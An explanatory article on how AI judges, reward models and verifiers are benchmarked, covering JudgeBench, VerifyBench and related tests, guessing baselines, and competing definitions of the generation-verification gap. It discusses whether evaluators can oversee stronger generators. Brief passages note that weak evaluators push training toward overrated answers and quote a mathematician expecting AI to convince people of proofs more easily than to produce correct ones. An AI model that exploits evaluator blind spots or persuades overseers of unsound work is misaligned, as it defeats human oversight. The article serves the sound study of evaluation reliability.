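# Benchmarks for AI judges and reward models, and whether evaluators fall behind the models they evaluate

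## How AI evaluators are used and how a benchmark tests them

An AI evaluator is a model that grades the output of another model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, need far more grades than people can supply, so they use other language models for much of the grading. Those models make mistakes too, and researchers build benchmarks to measure how often. A benchmark is a set of outputs that someone has already labeled as correct or incorrect, or as better or worse than one another, and an evaluator's score is how often its verdicts match those labels. The generator is the model that produces the outputs, and an evaluator is anything that grades them, including a person working with or without AI help.

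### Judges, reward models and critics

The easiest evaluator to set up is a judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to grade responses in words. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an influential early test of chatbots. The judge receives a user's question and two answers. Its instructions are to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore length and order, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two other arrangements, in which the judge scores a single response out of ten or grades it against a reference answer.

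A reward model returns a number. Developers usually make one by attaching a small layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into one score. A process reward model gives a score at the end of every step of a solution. The meaning of that score depends on the training labels. Lambert describes labels that mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which a faulty step sometimes does.

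A critic is a language model that looks for errors in an output and describes them. A verifier is an evaluator of any type used to judge whether an output or a step is correct.

These types overlap. A generative reward model, for instance, is both a judge and a reward model because it writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how to train one on the grades of older evaluators. Several frontier models grade the same responses against a rubric, or list of criteria, and the median grade on each criterion becomes the training target.

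Developers use all of these evaluators in three main ways, and the first is to rank models. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, uses an AI judge because grading by hand is laborious. Its developers had three legal experts grade a sample of responses, then chose Gemini 3.0 Pro as the judge because its marks correlated best with the experts' among the candidates.

The second use is training by reinforcement learning. The generator writes several responses, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from a reward model trained on human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores can also come from a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of this reward as a weighted sum of the scores on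 each criterion. In a small example from *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini model graded a four-billion-parameter generator's responses on about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The run had 50 training steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Grading all 12,800 responses cost about $12.

Third, an evaluator can choose among samples. In best-of-N selection, the generator answers the same question N times and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers train a model on the selected answers. A wrong grade misplaces a model in a ranking or lets one bad answer through, but in training it pushes the generator towards whatever the evaluator overrated.

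### From two scores to a preference

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The link between scores and pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If a reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that A is the preferred one is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

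If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that people prefer A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, with a penalty of $-\log P$ for each pair. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if people preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B.

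A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so a score of 2 does not mean that an answer is correct or even good. A reward model that produces such scores can rank two wrong answers without indicating that both are wrong.

### Four test formats

In the most common test, the evaluator sees two responses to the same question and has to pick the better one. A reward model passes if it gives the better response a higher score, by any margin. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The labels that mark the better response may be based on preference or on fact. In *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024), they reflect objective correctness.

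An evaluator is less likely to guess correctly when each question has more responses to choose from. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Unlike both of these formats, a step-level test does not guarantee that a right choice exists. The evaluator reads a whole solution, which may contain several errors or none, and marks each step as correct or incorrect. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. They also grade each solution as a whole, failing it if any step is wrong. In a variant of the task, the evaluator names the first wrong step. The chance of guessing correctly then depends on the length of the solution. With nine steps and the option "no error", a random pick is right one time in ten.

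In the fourth format, the evaluator gets a question, one response and a reference answer, and has to say whether the response matches the reference. Developers use simple programs that compare strings for this, but these can reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as "sodium chloride" instead of "NaCl". To measure how much this matters, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench* from reasoning problems in 41 sources and responses from 22 models. At least two people checked each response considered for the test. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. A rule-based checker, math-verify, judged 67% of the responses correctly. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached 95.9%, while a small Llama model with three billion parameters reached 61%. Random guessing would score 50%.

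Developers also use reference-based checking to train many reasoning models, so Yan and colleagues used several of the checkers to reward a small generator as it learned mathematics. Checkers that scored high on the benchmark clearly improved the generator, but weak ones could make it worse because they rewarded wrong answers too often.

### Two rates instead of one accuracy figure

*VerifyBench* includes equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses by design. An uneven split makes accuracy hard to interpret. If nine out of ten solutions are correct, an evaluator that approves all ten has 90% accuracy even though it missed the only incorrect one.

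Real data can be just as unbalanced. In *BioPRM* (2026), which tests step-checking on biological protocols, an evaluator that always answers "correct" has a step accuracy of 88.53%. *Verification Mirage* (2026) notes that overall accuracy depends on the proportion of correct and incorrect items, so it can change even when the evaluator doesn't.

The remedy is to count the two kinds of item separately. The acceptance rate of correct work is the share of correct outputs or steps that the evaluator calls correct; researchers also call it the true positive rate, or TPR. The error catch rate is the share of incorrect outputs or steps that the evaluator calls incorrect, also known as the true negative rate, or TNR. (Some work, *BioPRM* included, treats an error as the "positive" case, which swaps the labels.) Balanced F1 combines the two rates through their harmonic mean:

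$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}.$$

Balanced F1 is low whenever either the acceptance rate or the catch rate is low. The ordinary F1 score uses precision (here, the share of accepted items that are correct) in place of the catch rate. The evaluator that approves all ten solutions has an acceptance rate of 100%, a catch rate of 0% and a balanced F1 of 0. A second evaluator that wrongly rejects two of the nine correct solutions but catches the wrong one has a lower accuracy, 80% instead of 90%, but a balanced F1 of 87.5. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applies balanced F1 to whole proofs.

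Some researchers prefer balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct work an evaluator approves and the share of incorrect work it rejects. An evaluator that approves everything or rejects everything scores 50 out of 100. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of programs that check the work of AI agents, rescales the average so that such evaluators score 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

On the step-marking task of Pandit and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2 and a balanced F1 of only 24.7. Both scores are possible only if one of the underlying rates was about 98% and the other about 14%. The low one was the catch rate, since Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct. The paper takes 50 as the guessing level for both measures, which is right for a coin toss. But an evaluator that approved 90% of steps at random would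 get a balanced accuracy of 50 and a balanced F1 of 18. A balanced F1 below 50 can therefore come from a strong lean towards one verdict, and it does not prove that the verdicts are worse than chance.

A verifier can also reject too many correct answers. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from the one of the same name by Yan and colleagues, compared general language models with verifiers trained specifically to check answers. On mathematics, the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the specialised xVerify-8B-I had similar accuracy, 78% and 82%, when given the full response and allowed to output only a few words. But the general model accepted 92% of the correct answers and the specialised one only 56%, so a developer who trained a generator with the specialised verifier would withhold the reward from almost half of the generator's correct answers.

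VerifyBench-Hard, the harder companion set by Yan and colleagues, shows how much the baseline can matter. Of its 1,000 responses, 709 are wrong, so an evaluator that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 54.7%, and the best evaluators reached 87.9%. The way the responses were chosen also affects some scores. Yan and colleagues looked for responses on which five strong judges, including Llama-3.3-70B, had split three to two. At most three of the five can be right on such a response, which limits their average accuracy to about 60%, and they do average 61% on the finished set. A low score for any of these five models is therefore partly a result of the selection.

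### When no reference answer exists

Evaluators depend heavily on having a reference answer. When Yan and colleagues withheld it on their main set, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Of the twelve models tested this way, all but the smallest lost between 5 and 19 points. Reward models working without the reference ranked the correct response in each pair first only 62% to 78% of the time.

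Reference solutions exist only for problems that someone has already solved, and even then they may not be enough to judge a new solution. Pandit and colleagues built their test after AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Many solutions there are proofs, which can't be verified by checking a short final answer, so the evaluator has to find any flaw in the reasoning itself. These flaws may become subtler as generators improve, which raises the question of whether evaluators can keep up.

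## What it means for evaluators to lag generators

The statement that AI evaluators lag behind generators can mean any of four things:

1. A model judges its own outputs less well than it produces them.
2. The best evaluator available today misses errors made by the best generator available today.
3. People miss those errors too, whether they work alone or with AI help.
4. One or more of these shortfalls grows over time.

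None of these claims implies the others. A model may judge its own work poorly while another model, or an ordinary program, catches all its mistakes. A program may also succeed where human readers can't. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no human-readable paper and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the code the next day.

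The claim about growth also needs its own evidence. An evaluator that caught 60% of the errors of every new generator would miss a great deal each year, but its shortfall would stay the same. (Researchers can also state a lag as time, in months between a generator's release and the arrival of an evaluator that can catch its errors.)

The first claim is the oldest. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, whereas people usually find generating harder. A model fits this hypothesis if it understands less than a person who generates equally well, so it could fit even if it judged answers more accurately than it produced them. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong.

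The evidence from newer models is mixed. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, offered models' wrong answers back to them as options in multiple-choice questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose correctly 71% to 84% of the time. This is easier than judging a single answer, because one of the options is right. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that training a model to generate better answers brings no matching gain in checking its own work, but training it to check improves both abilities. Weak self-checking may therefore come largely from what developers train for.

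### Two opposite meanings of "the gap"

Much of this research uses the term "generation-verification gap". *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that researchers apply it to different things, including factual recall, reasoning and aesthetic judgment. The formulas also differ, and two of the most important ones move in opposite directions.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the improvement that comes from filtering or reweighting a generator's outputs. Let $f$ be the generator, $g$ the evaluator and $J(f)$ the average quality of the generator's outputs. If outputs are simply right or wrong, $J(f)$ is the generator's accuracy. The evaluator gives each output $y$ to a question $x$ a score $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. The reweighted generator produces each output with a probability proportional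 to its old probability times its weight:

$$f[w(\hat{u}_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\cdot w(\hat{u}_g(x,y)).$$

The gap is the difference in average quality:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

In the simplest case, the evaluator gives weight 1 to outputs that score above a threshold and discards the rest by giving them weight 0. If $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains by checking its own outputs.

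Song and colleagues illustrate this with a math problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The model answers five times. Three answers give the correct $10, one gives $6 and one gives $8, so accuracy is 60%. The same model then checks the answers. It accepts two of the correct ones and the $8, and rejects the third correct one and the $6. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, or 66.7%, so the gap is +6.7 percentage points.

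The gap is positive even though the model misjudged two answers out of five. To see how low the bar is, suppose that a share $p$ of the answers to a question is right, and that the evaluator has an acceptance rate of correct work $a$ and an error catch rate $c$. After filtering, the share of right answers is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)(1-c)},$$

which is greater than $p$ whenever $a + c$ is greater than 1. In other words, the evaluator's balanced accuracy only has to be above 50%. In the example, $a$ is 2/3 and $c$ is 1/2. A positive gap therefore shows that the evaluator's verdicts contain some information. It doesn't show that they are reliable, or that the model is better at checking than at producing.

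The size of the gap also depends on how much room the generator has to improve. A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. Here the gain is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, or about 17%.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, better described as "selection shortfall". This is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right, minus the accuracy of the answers the evaluator selects. In the babysitting example, coverage is 100% because at least one of the five answers is right. If the user receives one of the three accepted answers at random, it is right 66.7% of the time, so the shortfall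 is 33.3 points, while the gain from the same verdicts is 6.7 points.

The gain and the shortfall add up to 40 points, the difference between single-answer accuracy and coverage. If the samples stay the same, a better evaluator increases the gain and reduces the shortfall by the same amount. It therefore widens the gap that Song and colleagues define and narrows the one that Saad-Falcon and colleagues define.

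Real data show the same pattern. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generate 100 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Coverage was 81.0%. They then compared several ways of choosing an answer, including their own system, Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and judges, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate.

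| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Gain over first answer (points) | Selection shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 0 | 38.1 |
| Average score of ten leading reward models | 41.3% | −1.6 | 39.7 |
| Self-verification | 43.1% | +0.2 | 37.9 |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | +4.5 | 33.6 |
| Weaver | 72.1% | +29.2 | 8.9 |

Weaver has a gain of 29.2 and a selection shortfall of 8.9, so if an advantage for evaluation counts as positive, its result could correctly be reported as +29.2 or as −8.9. The gain can be negative, as it is for the plain average of ten reward models, but the selection shortfall can't be, because no method can select a right answer that isn't among the candidates.

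*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a third definition, under which a positive gap exists whenever verification is more accurate than generating a single answer. It counts majority voting as verification, so by this definition Llama has a positive gap of 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond even though no model judged an answer.

A large selection shortfall can also have causes other than a weak evaluator. A generator that picked at random among four options would be right 25% of the time, but its coverage after 100 tries would be almost 100%. The shortfall can also grow with the number of samples, even when neither model changes. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), it rose from 22.5 points with eight samples per problem to 30.9 points with 16. A blinded critic model also rejected the reasoning behind most of the correct answers it audited, and people who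 rechecked 20 of its verdicts agreed with all of them. So some of the coverage that evaluators failed to turn into accuracy came from right answers with bad reasoning.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people expect evaluators to have an advantage, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). If evaluation is easier than generation, people with AI help can supervise generators about as capable as they are, he argued. One of his examples is NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter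 of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

Leike also appeals to computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so this is little evidence about problems in general. Evaluating can also be harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. The generator can choose an easy case, while the evaluator has to deal with whatever it receives. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, add that generating gets easier when a larger share of the possible answers are right. The evaluator still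 has to separate barely right answers from barely wrong ones.

The intuition holds for Sudoku. Solving a standard puzzle can take a long search, but checking a filled-in grid means confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original clues are unchanged. But a model still has to be able to carry out the check. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on four-by-four puzzles, filtering had almost no effect on the accuracy of models with up to seven billion parameters, while it raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model from 8.8% to 25.8%.

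The advantage is smaller for a long proof with one unsupported step. The evaluator must examine every step, and a step described as obvious may take as much work to confirm as to derive. Even an evaluator that wrongly flags only 1% of sound steps would pass a sound 100-step proof just 37% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Flagging fewer steps would reduce these false alarms but make the evaluator more likely to miss the one unsupported step.

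Mathematicians met this problem after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in a plane, in May 2026. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), written by nine mathematicians, Victor Wang notes that checking went fairly smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

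A deliberately hidden flaw is harder still to find. Leike accepts that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. But confirming a flaw is usually much easier once someone has pointed it out. Critics depend on this, although a model may detect more errors than it describes (the generator-discriminator-critique gap).

Writing a proof in Lean makes it much easier to check because a program can go through every step, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes the more general point that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests makes later checking easier. This preparation can matter more than the size of the evaluator. When Chandak and colleagues had models grade answers to mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter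 model with the reference answer agreed almost perfectly with the true grades, while a 671-billion-parameter model without it did clearly worse.

Advice whose results take years to appear may be no easier to check than to give. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. An evaluator might immediately reject such a diet if it lacked an essential nutrient. If the diet has no obvious fault, the evaluator has to predict its effects, which requires much the same knowledge as giving good advice. Leike observes that many nutritional supplements lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, which suggests what can happen when buyers can't measure quality. Benchmarks for this kind of advice are also hard to build, because the correct labels don't exist until the results are in, and by then developers may have replaced the generator.

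### Why "percent judged correctly" and "percent solved" don't compare

Subtracting a model's accuracy at solving problems from its accuracy at judging answers doesn't show whether checking is easier, because guessing is right half the time on a pair of responses and almost never on an open problem. For example, a model that solves 40% of problems and judges 70% of response pairs correctly isn't necessarily better at judging.

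Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. As a generator it scores 40%. As a judge of pairs it gets those 40% right plus half of the remaining 60%, so it scores 70%. The whole 30-point lead comes from guessing. A model that knows 10% of the answers scores 10% as a generator and 55% as a judge, and one that knows 90% scores 90% and 95%. As the model improves, evaluation's lead over generation therefore shrinks from 45 points to 5, even though the model uses exactly the same knowledge for both tasks.

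Correcting an evaluator's score for guessing helps, but the form of the correction can reverse the comparison with generation. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time, so its balanced accuracy as an evaluator was 84%. Davidson and colleagues subtract the 50% that guessing would earn, which leaves 34 points. That looks worse than the 50% for generation, but a perfect evaluator would get only 50 points on this scale. Rescaling the result to run from 0 to 100 gives 68, which is higher than the generation score.

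Even the stretched scale doesn't make the two tasks equally hard, because the difficulty of judging depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. As Davidson and colleagues note, a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London". This may partly explain why Song and colleagues got such a different result on facts. When Qwen-2 models filtered their own answers to trivia questions, accuracy rose by less than one point. These models were older and weaker, but they also had to reject their own mistakes, which were plausible enough for them to have made.

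The unit of scoring also matters. In one comparison by Chandak and colleagues, a model saw each answer option separately and got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. Verification and generation scores were close under this rule. The rule is strict, since a model that judged each of ten options with 95% accuracy would pass only about 60% of the questions if its errors were independent.

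Finally, an evaluator can score above chance without knowing the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where chance is 10%, and 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. Right and wrong answers often differ in ways unrelated to the question, so an evaluator comparing two responses can score well above 50% without checking whether either one answers the question.

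## Telling a correct answer from a wrong one in hard pairs

An evaluator has fewer superficial clues when the same model wrote both answers. Tan and colleagues therefore built JudgeBench from 350 response pairs, each containing one right and one wrong answer from the same model. In 2024 they reported that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, did only slightly better on it than random guessing. How far this supports the claim that evaluators fall behind the models they evaluate depends on what a guessing judge would score and on how the researchers chose the pairs.

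### From MT-Bench to JudgeBench

Earlier tests were easier than JudgeBench. MT-Bench, from 2023, has 80 questions and measures how often a judge agrees with people's preferences. Those preferences are a poor guide on difficult material, because people may miss a mistake and favor the longer or more plausible answer. LLMBar, from the same year, has 419 items and labels answers by a more definite standard, whether they follow the instruction. In its adversarial part, the worse answer is superficially appealing. Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on all of these tests with the same prompt. It judged 79.5% of the MT-Bench pairs correctly, 91% of the ordinary LLMBar pairs, 70.7% of the adversarial ones and 56.6% of the JudgeBench pairs.

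JudgeBench builds each pair from a question that has a known answer and an automatic way to check responses. GPT-4o answers the question several times, and the researchers pair a right answer with a wrong one. They drop the question if the answers are all right or all wrong. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

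If the automatic checker rejected a right answer because of its format, a judge could pass by spotting the odd formatting. The researchers therefore had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, check the answers as well, and removed any on which the two checks disagreed. The finished set has 154 pairs on knowledge (from the college-level exam questions of MMLU-Pro), 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Right and wrong answers average almost the same length, 562 and 561 tokens (word fragments), so preferring longer answers doesn't help a judge.

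One question asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, given a limit on its output power. The right answer is 0.5 bits. The wrong answer, 0.7925 bits, comes from using the correct formula but treating the output power as the signal power, when the output also contains noise. Both solutions look competent, and a judge has to notice that the limit applies to the output.

Each judge sees every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt that asked only for a verdict, and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% with the Arena-Hard prompt. Reasoning models did much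 better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4% and, in early 2025, o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. The best reward model scored 64.3%.

With 350 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge part from 154 to 770 pairs, the scores of six models moved by up to about four points, but their ranking stayed the same.

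### What a guessing judge would score

Tan and colleagues compare all these scores with a guessing level of 50%, which is correct for a judge that sees each pair once. A judge that sees each pair in both orders and guesses at random each time is right twice on 25% of pairs, wrong twice on 25%, and contradicts itself on the other 50%, so its both-orders accuracy is 25%.

Suppose a judge knows the right answer for a share $k$ of the pairs and tosses coins on the rest. Its score is

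$$k + \frac{1-k}{4},$$

so a score of 50.9% implies that $k$ is about 0.34. Other habits of guessing give very different results.

| What the judge does when it doesn't know | Score from guessing alone | Share of pairs it knows if it scores 50.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each order | 25% | 34% |
| Always picks the answer shown first | 0% | 51% |
| Picks the same answer both times because of an irrelevant feature | 50% | 2% |

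These are modelling assumptions, as is the premise that the judge makes no mistakes on the pairs it knows. "Near chance" describes GPT-4o's score accurately only if its guesses follow the content of the answers, as in the last row. Some judges' choices clearly don't. With the plain prompt, the small model Mistral-7B picked the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments and scored 7.4%.

It is possible to estimate $k$ without knowing how a judge guesses. In every row of the table, guessing produces as many pairs judged right twice as wrong twice, so the two cancel out:

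$$k = P(\text{right twice}) - P(\text{wrong twice}).$$

Tan and colleagues report the contradiction rates needed here for judges trained specifically for grading. A 70-billion-parameter judge from Skywork was right both times on 57.4% of pairs and contradicted itself on 18.3%. It never declared a tie, so it must have been wrong both times on the remaining 24.3%, which puts $k$ at about 33%. A judge that tossed a coin would contradict itself on twice as many pairs as it got wrong both times. The Skywork judge got more pairs wrong both times than it contradicted itself on, so something in the wrong answers repeatedly led it to choose them.

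Among the weakest specialized judges, JudgeLM-7B scored 25.1% and contradicted itself on 59.7% of pairs, which is close to what random guessing would produce. PandaLM scored 13.1%, mainly because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments.

The same arithmetic affects the comparison between judges and reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter and guessing earns 50%. Skywork's best reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%, and Tan and colleagues describe reward models as on a par with much more powerful language models. But if both picked at random whenever they couldn't tell which answer was correct, the reward model could tell on 29% of the pairs and Claude on 52%. On the coding pairs, four of the five reward models got exactly half right.

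### When there is nothing to choose between

Judges' guessing is easiest to see when neither answer is better. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 40 pairs of identical answers and the option to declare a tie, which all three did every time. The models then judged, in both orders, 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements on a checklist.

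Llama-3.1-8B never declared a tie on these pairs. Shown each pair in both orders, it picked the same position both times on 58 pairs and the same answer both times on two. Qwen2.5-14B picked the same position on 32 pairs and the same answer on 27. The larger Qwen2.5-32B declared a tie in both orders on 34 pairs and in one order on 21. It picked the same position both times on five pairs and never picked the same answer both times.

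If the models guessed this way on JudgeBench and half of their choices were right, Llama would score about 2% from guessing and Qwen2.5-14B about 23%. The score from guessing therefore depends on the judge as well as the test. These figures are rough because two answers can meet the same checklist and still differ in quality, which is why Usami and colleagues left such pairs out of their main test.

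That test used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2. Two Qwen models never preferred one of two identical answers, and with a neutral prompt they chose the better of two different answers 82% and 87% of the time. A stricter prompt lowered these figures to 59% and 79%. In the checklist experiment, strict wording stopped Qwen2.5-32B from preferring one of two equal answers, but the model then detected only 50% of one-requirement differences, down from 94%. A judge can therefore look more reliable on equal pairs just because it declares more ties, including on pairs where one answer is better.

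### Pairs that GPT-4o found hard

JudgeBench includes only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so it doesn't estimate how often GPT-4o misjudges answers in general. Of the 1,400 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro, 347 met this condition. GPT-4o's score on the knowledge pairs therefore describes about a quarter of that sample.

This quarter still matters to anyone who uses an evaluator to choose among a model's samples, because no evaluator can change the result when all the samples are right or all are wrong. But the selection of pairs makes the test unusually hard for the model that wrote the answers. GPT-4o's expected difficulty with these pairs was part of the design, so its low score is weak evidence for that expectation.

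Tan and colleagues measured the effect by building 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's score fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, which put it ahead of Claude on the new pairs. Three other models, which had written neither set, scored between one and seven points lower on Claude's pairs than on GPT-4o's.

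Claude's pairs were somewhat harder for all the models, perhaps because a stronger generator makes subtler mistakes. The mix of subjects also changed, with knowledge questions rising from 44% of the old set to 57% of the new one. Neither explains why Claude lost almost 20 points, at least 12 more than any of the three outside models. Most of that loss probably comes from the selection of questions on which Claude itself was unreliable.

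A model's score on its own pairs shows how well it judges its own work on questions it can't answer reliably. Other judges' scores on those pairs matter more for finding out whether the best available evaluator can catch the model's mistakes. OpenAI released o1-preview about four months after GPT-4o, and o1-preview judged three-quarters of GPT-4o's pairs correctly. The remaining quarter is a substantial shortfall, but a much smaller one than GPT-4o's own score suggests.

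### Solving the problem and judging the answers

If checking were much easier than solving, a model should judge these pairs far better than it answers the underlying questions. Tan and colleagues had four models do both, using the Arena-Hard prompt for the judging.

| Model | Overall: solved / judged | Coding: solved / judged | Mathematics: solved / judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 73.8% / 59.5% | 58.9% / 75.0% |
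| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 88.1% / 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 66.7% / 50.0% | 67.9% / 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 64.3% / 26.2% | 37.5% / 64.3% |

(The original table has 63.3% for Llama's mathematics solutions and 67.9% for reasoning. No whole number of correct solutions out of 56 gives 63.3%, but both figures work if the columns are swapped, as they are here.)

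Overall scores for solving and judging are close, and models that solve more problems also tend to judge better. The close scores don't mean the two tasks are equally hard, since guessing helps a judge more than a solver. GPT-4o's score as a solver also partly reflects the design, because the questions were chosen for
 drawing both right and wrong answers from it, which made a middling score likely.

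In coding, all four models solved more problems than they judged correctly, and correcting the judging scores for guessing would widen the gap. Gemini solved 27 of the 42 problems but picked the correct program in 11 pairs, about as many as random guessing would give. One likely reason is that a program can fail on a single unusual input. A model can write a correct program by following a familiar method, but to reject a faulty one it has to find the input that breaks it, and the judges had to do this without running the code.

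In mathematics, all four models scored higher as judges than as solvers, though Llama's lead was a single problem. If the judges guessed at random when they couldn't tell which answer was correct, then GPT-4o could tell on 67% of the pairs and Gemini on 52%, still more than they solved. But Claude could tell on only 55% and Llama on 60%, less than they solved. The mathematics result therefore doesn't establish that checking is easier than solving for all four models. The subsets are also small, and on 42 coding pairs a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

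### How to read the scores of 2026

Scores on JudgeBench have risen a long way since then. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.3% using gpt-oss-120b as the judge, with no training for this task. The judge lists the differences between the two answers and writes weighted criteria for that pair. It then compares the answers on each criterion, on a scale from −2 to 2, and a separate calculation combines the results into a verdict.

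The 93.3% isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores, for two reasons. The first is that Jia and colleagues, who also show each pair in both orders, label contradictory verdicts "Same" and treat them as ties. They don't appear to count these ties as wrong, since the 89.1% accuracy and 12.4% "Same" rate they report for another judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, add up to more than 100%. The "Same" rate for gpt-oss-120b is 4.7%, so its score under the original rule would be about 89% if the 93.3% leaves ties out, or about 91% if each tie earns half a point.

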